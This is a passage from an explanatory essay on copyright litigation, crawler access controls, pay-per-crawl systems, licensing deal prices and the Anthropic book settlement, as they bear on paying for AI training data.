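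The department also wants judges to treat training and output as separate uses. It argues that training reveals nothing to the public, so any harm that outputs might later cause is irrelevant to whether the training was fair. Yet when it lists the benefits of training, it cites people using models to write stories, compose songs and edit articles, which all involve outputs. If those outputs count in the developer's favour, the department needs another reason why the sales they take from other authors don't count against the developer. The department would answer that copyright law is concerned only with substitutes for protected expression, while the public benefit can be of any kind. That is a respectable argument, but it depends very little on separating training from output.

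Sag agrees with the department about dilution but thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces new stories closely copying J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He says it would be artificial to ignore those stories when deciding whether the training was fair. He would still judge training and output separately, but let what a developer does about outputs influence the ruling on training. This seems better than the department's version, because it gives developers a reason to stop their models from reproducing articles and doesn't condemn a whole model over one paragraph that someone got it to reproduce.

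The statement has political weight but isn't law. The department says it wants to protect America's lead in AI, and it argues that licence fees would leave training to the largest companies. It calls the Copyright Office's reasoning "threadbare" and says that judges don't have to defer to it. Judges don't have to defer to the department either, and Sag notes that the judge is free to ignore the filing.

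### The New York Times against OpenAI

The department filed its statement in the case that may matter most to publishers. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan now handles that suit together with others from news organisations and book authors. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. In October 2026 the news organisations asked Stein not to rule that the training was fair use, arguing that the companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. OpenAI has quoted twenty briefs that support its position, several of which criticise the market dilution theory. Stein had not yet ruled at the start of November.

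The *Times* has some advantages over the authors who sued in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce portions of its articles, which the *Bartz* authors didn't allege about their books. OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent this. News publishers can also point to dozens of licences, while Thomson Reuters had none with outsiders. And Stein must follow the New York appeals court, which counted missed fees against Texaco. But the same court refused to count them in the Grateful Dead case and approved Google's book scanning, so its decisions also help OpenAI. *Ross* comes from a different circuit and doesn't bind Stein.

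The publishers' biggest difficulty is that copyright may not forbid what hurts them most. If a chatbot reports in its own words that a minister took a bribe, the newspaper that uncovered the story may lose a visit and perhaps a subscriber, but the chatbot has taken only a fact, which copyright does not protect. The dilution theory would let a judge count such losses, which is probably why so much of the argument is about it.

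Retrieval raises somewhat different questions from training, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia, treats the two separately in a brief. When a chatbot fetches a newspaper article to answer a question about that morning's news, its purpose is much closer to the newspaper's own. It uses one identifiable article, it may repeat some of the wording, and its answer can replace an immediate visit to the newspaper's site. The owner has a stronger case on all of these points than with training, where the article is one among billions. A judge could reasonably decide that training is fair and that some retrieval isn't. The US Department of Justice's statement covers only training, which leaves that possibility open.

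If that happened, publishers would have a legal basis for charging when an AI product uses their pages in an answer, which is roughly what Thompson and O'Reilly want. They would still have no legal basis for charging for the older articles that the models learned from.

Other judges may also rule soon. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that in October 2026 the judge seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called the company's arguments "slippery" and said she couldn't get clear answers about which outputs were at issue. Neither hearing is a sound basis for predicting the outcome. A group of authors is also suing Databricks and MosaicML over training on Books3, the collection of unauthorised copies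 that was part of the Pile. The court has moved the hearing on fair use from 30 October to 18 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026).

### The European opt-out

The European Union has specific exceptions to copyright rather than a general fair use rule. A 2019 directive includes one for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer to find patterns. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations and libraries have a separate exception for scientific research, which owners can't opt out of. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations.

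This opt-out rule largely avoids the circularity that troubles American judges. An owner who opts out has a right to refuse and can therefore ask for a fee, while one who does nothing allows the copying for free. The rule favours organisations that know about it and employ someone who can implement the opt-out. It does little for a person who put up pages about moths years ago and hasn't looked at the code since.

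European courts still have to decide whether the exception covers every part of training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT could reproduce much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised them, that storing them in its parameters was itself a form of copying, and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this copying. On this reasoning, an owner may have a claim without having opted out, at least for works that a model can reproduce. This helps owners of famous songs more than owners of ordinary web pages, because a model is far more likely to memorise text that appears thousands of times in its training data. The ruling came from a court of first instance, so higher courts can overturn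 it.

In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher objected when Google's chatbot summarised one of its articles. A Hungarian court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind courts in every member state. The Hungarian court asked whether training counts as reproduction, whether the exception for text and data mining covers it, and whether the provider is responsible when an answer contains part of a publisher's text. These questions also matter for retrieval because they cover the chatbot's answers as well as its training.

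Even a clear right to opt out has practical limits. It comes too late for the copies that developers already hold, and a reservation of rights on a newspaper's site may not accompany an article that someone reposts elsewhere. A reservation also works only if the crawler checks for it and obeys it.

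## Charging crawlers for access

Website owners can charge AI developers for access even if courts decide that training never needs permission. A crawler can't copy a page until the site's server sends it, and the owner can configure the server to refuse requests until the developer pays. Similarly, a museum can charge people to see a painting that nobody holds copyright in, because it controls the building.

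The comparison breaks down afterwards. A museum visitor goes home without the painting, but a crawler leaves with a perfect copy of the page.

### From request to payment

When a site charges a crawler, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The crawler asks for a page and gives its name. OpenAI's training crawler, for instance, calls itself GPTBot.
2. The server, or a company that handles the site's traffic, checks that name against the owner's rules.
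3. It sends the page, refuses, or replies with a price.
4. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with proof of payment and gets the page.

Most sites only publish robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of the site crawlers should stay out of, which can be the whole site. The format dates from 1994, and *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes its limits. A site owner can allow or disallow a crawler by name, but can't set a price or allow a crawler to index the site while refusing to let it collect training data. Nothing enforces the file either, so a crawler that ignores it can still get the pages.

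Step 1 is also weak, because any program can call itself GPTBot or pretend to be an ordinary browser. A draft standard called Web Bot Auth would fix part of this. The crawler's operator publishes a cryptographic key on its website and signs each request, so the server can check who sent it. A signature doesn't prove that the operator is honest about how it will use the page. A site also can't refuse every unsigned request, because requests from human readers are unsigned too.

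Every web server response carries a status code, such as 404 for a missing page. Code 402, "Payment Required", went almost unused for decades, but some payment systems now use it to charge for access. Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments* explains how x402, a payment protocol created by Coinbase, uses the code to quote a price and collect payment in stablecoins. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, in private testing since July 2025, also uses code 402, but Cloudflare bills the AI company and passes the money on. Prices might also come to depend on the purpose of a visit. According to Southern, sites may charge agents less if they state their purpose.

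Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed in 2025, is a standard for stating licence terms. A site's owner adds a link in robots.txt to a licence that software can read. The licence can require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee whenever an AI product uses the page in an answer. Digiday describes the standard as part of the groundwork for a more structured market. But a licence file, like robots.txt, can't stop a crawler, so the terms have to be enforced some other way.

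### Blocking by a network

Cloudflare can enforce an owner's rules because requests pass through its network before they reach the site. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. Blocking works on single-purpose crawlers such as GPTBot. But Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, and a site that blocks Google's will disappear from Google's search results. Multipurpose crawlers made up more than 36% of the crawler activity that Weiss and colleagues could classify.

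In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block these crawlers too, on sites that had refused training. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that the company dropped the plan. Site owners can now choose a setting that blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI but admits those of the three search companies, with a line in robots.txt asking them not to train on the pages. Microsoft aims to start reading that line in early 2027. A stricter setting blocks all of these crawlers, but the site then loses its place in search.

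Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents this as a model shared with the three companies. It gives site owners a better choice than they had before, but while they can block OpenAI, they can only ask Google to respect their wishes. Matthew Prince told Stratechery in September 2025 that within a year Google would let publishers keep their pages out of its AI summaries, either voluntarily or because regulators forced it to. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has since required Google to do so.

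### How much of the web restricts AI crawlers

In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces where AI datasets come from, carried out the best-known early audit of website restrictions on AI crawlers. Chowdhury summarises its findings on 14,000 domains whose text went into three widely used training collections. In April 2023 almost none of them restricted AI crawlers. A year later, robots.txt rules restricted more than 5% of the tokens in those collections, and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted far more, 45% of one collection, and often contradicted the same site's robots.txt file.

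Later studies have mostly counted sites instead of tokens. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites and 25.2% of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot in August and September 2025.

Zyte, a company that sells scraping tools, looked at 11,100 popular sites for its 2026 report. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Andrews, presents the headline figure that 39.9% of them turn AI crawlers away. But only 12.7% refuse an AI crawler by name. The other 27.2% refuse all bots, and Andrews concedes that some of those rules may predate the argument about AI by a decade. The 12.7% is therefore a better measure of deliberate refusal. That share varies widely by industry, and among newspapers it is 64%.

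The newest count, from November 2026, is in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), which covers 569 startups' websites. Of these, 17.9% mention an AI crawler in robots.txt, though a mention can allow a crawler as well as block it. Only three sites block any of the crawlers used for AI search. Rijo reports that among Cloudflare's customers, 17% of sites block AI training and under 1% block search.

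These counts use different samples and methods, so they can't show a trend. But in all of them, owners are much more willing to refuse training than search. In Zyte's data, five sites refuse GPTBot for every one that explicitly allows it, while the ratio for OpenAI's search crawler is only two to one. Owners seem to be applying the old exchange, in which they let crawlers copy their pages in return for visitors. A developer that obeyed all these rules could still train on most of the web, but would lose many newspapers.

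### How often crawlers ignore the rules

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots were most likely to comply when a site asked them to slow down and least likely when it asked them to stay out entirely. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied more than press reports had suggested, and only slightly less than the crawlers that marketing firms use to study search rankings. Compliance varied widely among individual bots.

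TollBit, which sells licensing and bot-monitoring services to publishers, reported that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in the last quarter of 2025 went against explicit instructions in robots.txt, according to Digiday. A later TollBit report, described in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026), covers only agents that fetch pages for users in Europe, so the 15% figure is not evidence that crawlers now follow robots.txt more often.

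Companies can argue that a program fetching one page at a person's request is more like a browser than a crawler. That might excuse some of these visits, but not the use of a false identity. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler, an accusation Chowdhury cites. TollBit and Cloudflare both sell protection against this behaviour, so they gain from publicising it. But it may be more common than they report, because nobody can count the disguised crawlers that go undetected.

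### What sites have earned

No public total exists for what pay-per-crawl systems have earned, but the available evidence suggests the amount is small. Cloudflare hasn't named any crawler that pays through its system, according to a guide by the advertising technology group Prebid. Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*, calculates that a million paid fetches at the minimum price would bring in $1,000 before Cloudflare takes its share. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026), which studied a computer hardware site, had to assume a typical price of two cents an article because most publishers had no record of what crawlers would pay.

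Cloudflare also has a newer service, the Monetization Gateway. Lohe, Ridgely and Papper write in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that customers will be able to charge for web pages, datasets and software tools. The early users that Cloudflare names are charging for the use of AI models, data connections and tools, rather than for articles.

If an article costs $1,000 to produce, its owner would have to sell 50,000 copies at two cents each to cover that. But an AI company needs only one copy for training, so sales to a hundred companies would bring in two dollars. Retrieval offers more chances to charge, since a product might use the same article to answer thousands of questions, but a company that stores the page after the first fetch pays only once.

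Today's crawler traffic is also a poor guide to future sales. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, says that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. If each fetch cost money, AI companies would surely cut those first. Only site owners with unusual content could raise their prices and still keep many buyers.

Conroy admits that crawling is "a crude measure of value", because a page might be crawled once and then cited in thousands of answers. Cloudflare is therefore experimenting with Pay Per Use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, pays when a publisher's page appears in its results. Charging for use seems fairer, but use is harder to check. Site owners can see every fetch in their own logs, but under Pay Per Use they have to trust the company that is paying, because payment is based on the uses that buyers report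 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

### Copies the site doesn't control

Even if a site blocks every crawler, developers can still get its pages from older copies, reposts and archives such as Common Crawl. Chowdhury, who has designed a charging system, acknowledges that no such system can control what happens to a page after the server sends it.

Facts get out even more easily, because when a newspaper that blocks crawlers publishes a scoop, open sites can report it in their own words. This is less of a problem for a publisher with a large collection of detailed product tests, which few people would bother to restate in full.

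A paywall is a stronger barrier than a list of banned crawlers, because a crawler can't get past it just by pretending to be an ordinary reader. A paywall may also matter in court. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) covers filings that the court unsealed in September 2026 in *The New York Times*' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its title indicates that the dispute now includes an alleged paywall violation, which the publishers' side hopes will defeat the fair use defence.

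If the publishers prove their allegations, they could argue that their position is closer to the plaintiffs' in *Bartz*, where the judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. But getting past a paywall isn't the same as downloading from a pirate site, and a judge could consider the access and the training separately, as the judge in *Bartz* did.

### Other visitors shut out

Blocking also affects people who have nothing to do with AI companies. The Data Provenance Initiative warned that publishers trying to stop commercial training crawlers would also block archives and researchers, because robots.txt can't distinguish between them. For example, academics also use Common Crawl's archive to study the web. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that among sites that mention Common Crawl's crawler, twelve refuse it for every one that allows it. The report also found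 233 rules against the crawler of Turnitin, which checks student essays for plagiarism, and none allowing it.

If an archive can't copy a page and the site later closes, the page may be lost permanently. But an AI developer can usually find another page on the same subject.

Chowdhury's proposed file would let an owner set different terms for each purpose. In his example, archives get articles for free while training crawlers pay a fifth of a cent per request. A commercial crawler could still claim to be an archive, but it would have to sign the claim, so the owner would know who was responsible if the claim was found to be false.

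### The companies in between

Few publishers can build the systems to charge crawlers themselves, so other companies do it for a share of the money. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), by Courtney Radsch, counts more than a dozen such intermediaries, up from a handful in 2024. They include startups such as TollBit and ProRata, as well as Cloudflare and Microsoft. Radsch thinks they give publishers useful information and control. But most of the startups depend on venture capital, and the large technology companies could buy them.

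Her main worry is what she calls the "publisher double bind". AI products from companies such as Google and Microsoft draw visitors away from publishers, so publishers need licensing income, but that income increasingly passes through systems the same companies control. She compares this to online advertising, where Google came to run so much of the market between publishers and advertisers that it became an illegal monopoly. Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, so Brookings has little to gain from the criticism.

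The double bind applies less to Cloudflare, because it has no chatbot that competes with publishers. But Cloudflare works for both publishers and AI companies, and Weiss and colleagues say that nearly 80% of leading AI companies use it. Radsch warns that intermediaries' fees will be hard to change once they become normal. Publishers can't easily judge whether the fees are fair, because Cloudflare doesn't disclose its share. The Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI* recommends limits on infrastructure companies' control over prices or access.

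Chowdhury would avoid the problem by letting any site run the exchange on its own server. His prototype adds less than a millisecond to each request, so the extra computation is no obstacle. Persuading crawler operators to sign their requests and pay would be much harder for a small site than for a network that handles a fifth of the web.

### The dispute over micropayments

Ben Werdmuller thinks tiny payments are a bad way to fund journalism even if the technology works. In *Why micropayments can't save news*, he compares them to display advertising. Both reward publishers for attracting as many views as possible and spending as little as possible on each article, which is how the web got so much clickbait. With micropayments, a publisher also has to persuade readers to pay for every article. He thinks membership is better for both a newspaper and the readers who trust it.

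A misleading headline can fool a software agent much as it can fool a person, because the agent has to decide whether to buy an article before seeing it. The agent could keep a record of which sites' articles had turned out not to be worth the price. Werdmuller would dislike that too, because the AI company's idea of a trustworthy source would then shape what all its users read. He does accept micropayments for plain facts and datasets, such as a local paper's event listings.

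Cosmin Ene, who runs the payments company Supertab, argues the opposite in The Rebooting, a newsletter that partners with his company. He says quick, single purchases suit agents better than subscriptions, and that publishers can find the right price by lowering it until agents start to buy. Ene would charge for retrieval and leave training aside. TollBit's figures, reported in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, support that choice. They show training crawls falling by about 15% during 2025 and retrieval rising by about 33%. But Cloudflare's figures show training making up a growing share of crawler requests into 2026, so it isn't clear which use is growing faster.

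The newsletter itself raises the question of whether companies will pay for access. Jon Roberts, an executive at the magazine publisher People Inc., replies that some already do, and that scraping by companies worth billions proves there is demand. But scraping only proves demand at a price of zero. If the pages weren't free, some of those companies would presumably pay a little for them, and others would use different pages.

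Werdmuller would rather have agents read what their users already subscribe to, and invite users to join publications they like. Chowdhury's design allows the first part by letting an agent prove that it is acting for a subscriber without revealing who that is. The reader would then pay the publication, as before, and the AI company might pay nothing.

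## What AI companies pay and what they get for it

Most of the known money comes from private contracts, which AI companies negotiate with one owner at a time. The best known is OpenAI's contract with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Times* of London. The *Journal* reported in May 2024 that the contract was worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI's official announcement, *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), doesn't give a sum.

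Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) tracks more than 40 agreements but warns that both parties have confirmed the terms of only a minority. Many other deals never become public. In Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a former Meta dealmaker guesses that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every announced one. The known prices are probably higher than average, since companies have more reason to talk about a big deal than a small one.

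### Prices by type of material

Many of the sums below come from a price list by the business news site Quartz and from *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026), which surveys deals from 2020 to 2025. Kazlauskas runs Vana, a startup that pools people's personal data, so she has a financial interest in data having a price. "Disclosed" means the seller gave the figure, and "reported" means it came from the press.

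| Material | Seller and buyer | Date | Sum and term | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | News Corp to OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | Reported (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas) |
| News | *New York Times* to Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year, multi-year | Reported (Quartz) |
| News | News Corp to Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Reported (Davies) |
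| Forum posts | Reddit to Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Reported (404 Media) |
| Books | HarperCollins to Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a title | Reported (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas) |
| Journals | Wiley to an unnamed technology company | Fiscal 2024 | $23 million, followed by a second deal for $21 million | First sum disclosed, second reported (Quartz) |
| Journals | Informa (Taylor & Francis) to Microsoft | By 2024 | $10 million for initial access | Reported (Quartz) |
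| Images | Shutterstock to large technology companies | By 2024 | $25–50 million per deal | Disclosed (Quartz) |
| Images | Freepik to unnamed AI companies | 2024 | About $6 million for 200 million images | Reported (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas) |
| Video | Independent creators to OpenAI and Meta | January 2025 | About $5 million in all, at $1–4 a minute | Reported (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas) |
| Expert work | Mercor to several AI labs | 2025 | About $450 million a year from all clients | Reported (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas) |

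Other news publishers got less than News Corp in the first wave of deals, in 2023 and 2024. According to Quartz, OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay Axel Springer, the owner of Politico and Business Insider, about $13 million a year for three years, and the *Financial Times* $5–10 million a year. The magazine group Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., got at least $16 million a year.

Meta has been the busiest new buyer. It signed seven publishers in December 2025, then News Corp, and most recently the magazine publisher Condé Nast. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Condé Nast's departing chief executive told a staff meeting about the multi-year deal, but the sum is not public. *Pay Us for Our Content* (Patrick White, 2026) cites a report that Google secretly agreed to pay the European publisher Mediahuis €40 million.

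An AI licensing fee of $50 million a year is small for a company the size of News Corp, but nearly all of it is profit because the articles already exist. Rob Kelly, who keeps a spreadsheet of AI licensing deals, calls such money "gravy". He argues in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that the fee could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

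Reddit's 2024 stock market filing disclosed data licences worth at least $203 million over two to three years, according to 404 Media. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company made $847 million from advertising and $48 million in "other revenue", the line that covers data licensing. So even one of the best-known sellers of training data gets only about 5% of its revenue from licensing it.

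Reddit's shares fell 21% in a day in July 2026 after it disappointed investors by announcing no new data deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Earlier that month, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew its contract with Google, because Google's AI answers were taking visitors away from Reddit.

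The Mercor figure is the annual revenue of a company that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to write training material, and some of it goes to those experts. Still, it is nearly three times the combined yearly value of the six news contracts whose annual sums are known. AI companies seem more willing to commission new material than to pay for material they may already have copied.

### Five ways to set a price

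Oderinwale and Kazlauskas sort the deals by how buyers and sellers arrive at a price:

1. In per-unit pricing, the buyer pays for each book, song or minute of video. Some independent musicians get between €0.30 and €2 a track. This works when the units are easy to count and a publisher or platform can negotiate for many creators at once.
2. In aggregate licensing, the buyer pays a fixed fee to use a whole collection or feed for a limited time. News Corp and Reddit sell this way, as do most of the other large sellers.
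3. In service-based pricing, the buyer pays for work on data that already exists. Scale AI, for instance, pays people to label and clean data, then charges AI companies for the result.
4. In commissioning, the buyer pays for new data. Mercor's clients typically pay an hourly rate for each expert plus a fee for the platform.
5. An open commons costs the buyer nothing. Governments, research funders or volunteers pay for datasets such as the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures.

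An open commons is an unusual pricing mechanism because its data is free, but it limits what sellers can charge for datasets that are only slightly better. The survey also describes implicit exchange, in which people get a free service and the company gets rights over what they type or post. It calls this "a fifth" category as well, although it describes six in total. Reddit, for example, could sell its users' posts to Google because users had already granted it the rights through the terms of service.

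The survey is more useful for these categories than for statistics about licences. Its list of 24 major deals includes the sale of a 49% stake in Scale AI for $14.3 billion and the *Bartz* settlement, neither of which is a licence. It also lists News Corp's contract with OpenAI as exclusive and says that exclusivity raised the price, which is hard to reconcile with News Corp's later deal with Meta. Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* finds that most contracts leave the seller free to sell to others, as one would expect for a nonrival good.

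### What the fee buys

A single fee can pay for several quite different things.

The first thing AI companies buy is the archive, everything the seller has already published. News Corp's contract covers current and archived material from its main newspapers, but not from its other businesses, such as HarperCollins. A developer that has already copied the free pages is paying for the paywalled parts, cleaner files, or permission it may not legally need.

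A buyer who also wants new material has to keep paying for it. This gives the seller something to withhold when the contract comes up for renewal.

*Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters* (Fischer, 2024) reports that Meta bought retrieval rights from Reuters in 2024 for real-time answers about news and current events. Display rights cover what the user sees in the answer. According to its announcement, OpenAI may show News Corp's content in response to questions. A company could have one right without the other. For example, it might be allowed to use an article to check a fact but not to quote it.

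Technical access means a dependable way to collect the material, usually through an API, which lets one program request data from another. Some contracts also include technical support and a dashboard showing how the buyer uses the content. Sellers can make this access more valuable by closing the free alternative. Reddit plans to shut its old public data API in March 2027 but will honour existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026).

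Finally, the buyer may get a release, in which the owner gives up the right to sue over past copying. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha* ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal in June 2026, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026). A release covers only the owner and buyer who agree to it. *The New York Times* licenses its work to Amazon while suing OpenAI, as CJR points out.

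Some sellers want more than cash. News Corp's deal reportedly includes credits for OpenAI's products. Reddit wants chatbots to name it as the source and send users to its site. Yelp's deal with OpenAI puts a button in chatbot answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote through Yelp. These customers may be worth more to Yelp than a fee for its reviews.

One payment usually covers several of these things, so nobody outside the negotiation can say how much of it is for training. For example, Meta's 2026 deal with the broadcaster Newsmax covers archived and current material, for training and for answering users' searches, according to MediaPost's *Meta Forges AI Content Deal With Newsmax* (2026).

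### The move towards retrieval

Buyers seem to be paying more for retrieval than they used to. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals. But a deal can include training without emphasising it, so the shift could be much smaller than his comparison suggests.

In November 2025, People Inc. agreed to sell content through a Microsoft marketplace that charges for each use. According to Digiday, People Inc.'s chief executive called this "a la carte", in contrast to OpenAI's "all you can eat" lump sum. Bruell reports in *Marketplaces Are the Next Frontier in Publisher Deals With AI Companies* that Amazon and Factiva, a news database owned by Dow Jones, are also setting up marketplaces. Reddit has discussed a contract under which it would earn more as its posts became more useful in AI answers.

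This makes sense for the buyers, who may need permission for some retrieval even if training turns out to be fair use.

But AI companies still pay flat fees and buy training rights. People Inc. describes its more recent deal with Meta as "all-you-can-eat" too, and Newsmax sold training rights in July 2026. Kelly himself thinks the models have not run out of material to train on.

### The Bartz settlement

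The largest payment is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle authors' claims over its pirated copies of their books. Judge Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. After he retired, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the terms. The settlement covers 482,460 books, far fewer than Anthropic downloaded. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a copyright registered by certain deadlines. An author whose publisher failed to register the copyright gets nothing from the settlement but can still sue.

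The $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,000 per book before legal fees and costs. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the books by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates a payment of roughly $3,127 per claimed book, because unclaimed money goes to the other claimants and the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. For many books, the author has to share this with a publisher.

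Anthropic was due to pay in instalments until September 2027, but its stock market flotation in November 2026 made the last $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that authors started receiving them that week, at about $2,203 a book. Two excluded law firms have appealed over fees, and one author filed an appeal against the settlement.

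Anthropic probably paid the $3,000 for having taken and kept pirated copies, although Faisal describes it as a price on the text used to train Claude.

Most importantly, the pirated library was the only issue on which the authors could still have won at trial. Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but he had refused to excuse the piracy. If Anthropic had bought and scanned the same books, as it did with many others, his ruling would have let it train on them without paying the authors anything more.

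The sum also has no connection to what a model learns from a book, since a short cookbook gets the same as a thousand-page history. US law lets courts award damages for each infringed work, from $750 for an ordinary case to $150,000 for a wilful one. The settlement pays about four times the minimum.

Anthropic didn't get to keep the books either. It has to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gives it no right to use these works in future. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but not claims over what Claude produces or over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Some authors asked for a licensing scheme, and the judge replied that this went beyond the settlement. Anthropic also stated that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If that is right, the $1.5 billion didn't pay for any of the data used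 to train those models.

The release covers past training as well as downloading, so Anthropic also got some protection in case a higher court disagreed with Alsup. But given his ruling, that protection was probably worth much less than avoiding a trial over piracy.

### From one book to the whole web

Still, $3,000 is one of the few public figures attached to a single work, and it's tempting to apply it to everything else. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, so the calculation goes like this:

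1. $3,000 divided by 0.13 million tokens is about $23,077 per million tokens.
2. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 million lots of a million tokens.
3. 15 million times $23,077 is about $346 billion.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say researchers face a "data wall" at roughly 15 trillion tokens of public internet text. That is about as much text as 115 million books contain. At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a title for training rights, it would cost about $577 billion.

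Nobody is going to pay $346 billion. Matthew Prince estimated that the web earns about $10 billion a year from advertising outside closed platforms, so that sum is nearly 35 years of such revenue. At the same rate per word, the owner of a site with 20,000 words about moths would get $600, probably far more than most such sites have ever earned.

What a buyer pays for the works it wants most is a poor guide to what it would pay for the rest, so this calculation can't support a publisher's claim about how much AI companies owe or a developer's claim that paying for training data is impossible. Microsoft paid $5,000 for books it chose, from a publisher that had already selected and edited them, and it could turn down any title it didn't think was worth the money. Most web pages haven't been selected or edited in this way, and many repeat one another. The news contracts are selective too. According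 to the Reuters Institute, OpenAI seems to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest.

The *Bartz* figure is an even worse guide, because the law of damages set its scale. It doesn't show what the works in that case were worth as training data, let alone what other works are worth.

If AI companies instead set a combined budget of $10 billion for the same 15 trillion tokens and paid equally for each one, the rate would be about $667 per million tokens. They would pay $87 for a book and $17 for the site about moths.

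## How the value of a single work to a model is measured and bargained over

Paying the same rate for every token is simple, but it doesn't reflect how much a model gains from the text. The buyer should care about a work's marginal value, which is how much better or more profitable a model becomes when the developer adds that work to its training data. A developer that already has a thousand reports of a football match gets almost nothing from one more, while the only manual for an old lathe could let its model answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

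The direct way to measure a work's value to a model is to train the model twice, once with the work and once without it, and compare the results. If N is the whole collection and v(N) is the value of a model trained on it, the marginal value of work i is v(N) minus v(N without i). Researchers call this the leave-one-out score.

### Why one book hardly matters

The measured value of almost any single work in a large collection is close to zero. One book is about one part in 115 million of the public text on the internet, and much of what it contains also appears elsewhere, in reviews, summaries and other books on the subject. Two training runs on identical data also give slightly different models, because they start from random numbers, so a small real effect cannot be distinguished from random variation.

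In *Kadrey*, an expert witness for Meta put the effect of a single book on Llama's benchmark scores at less than 0.06%, "no different from noise". That figure can only be a loose upper bound, because if every book added 0.06%, the 196,640 books in Books3 would raise a score more than a hundredfold.

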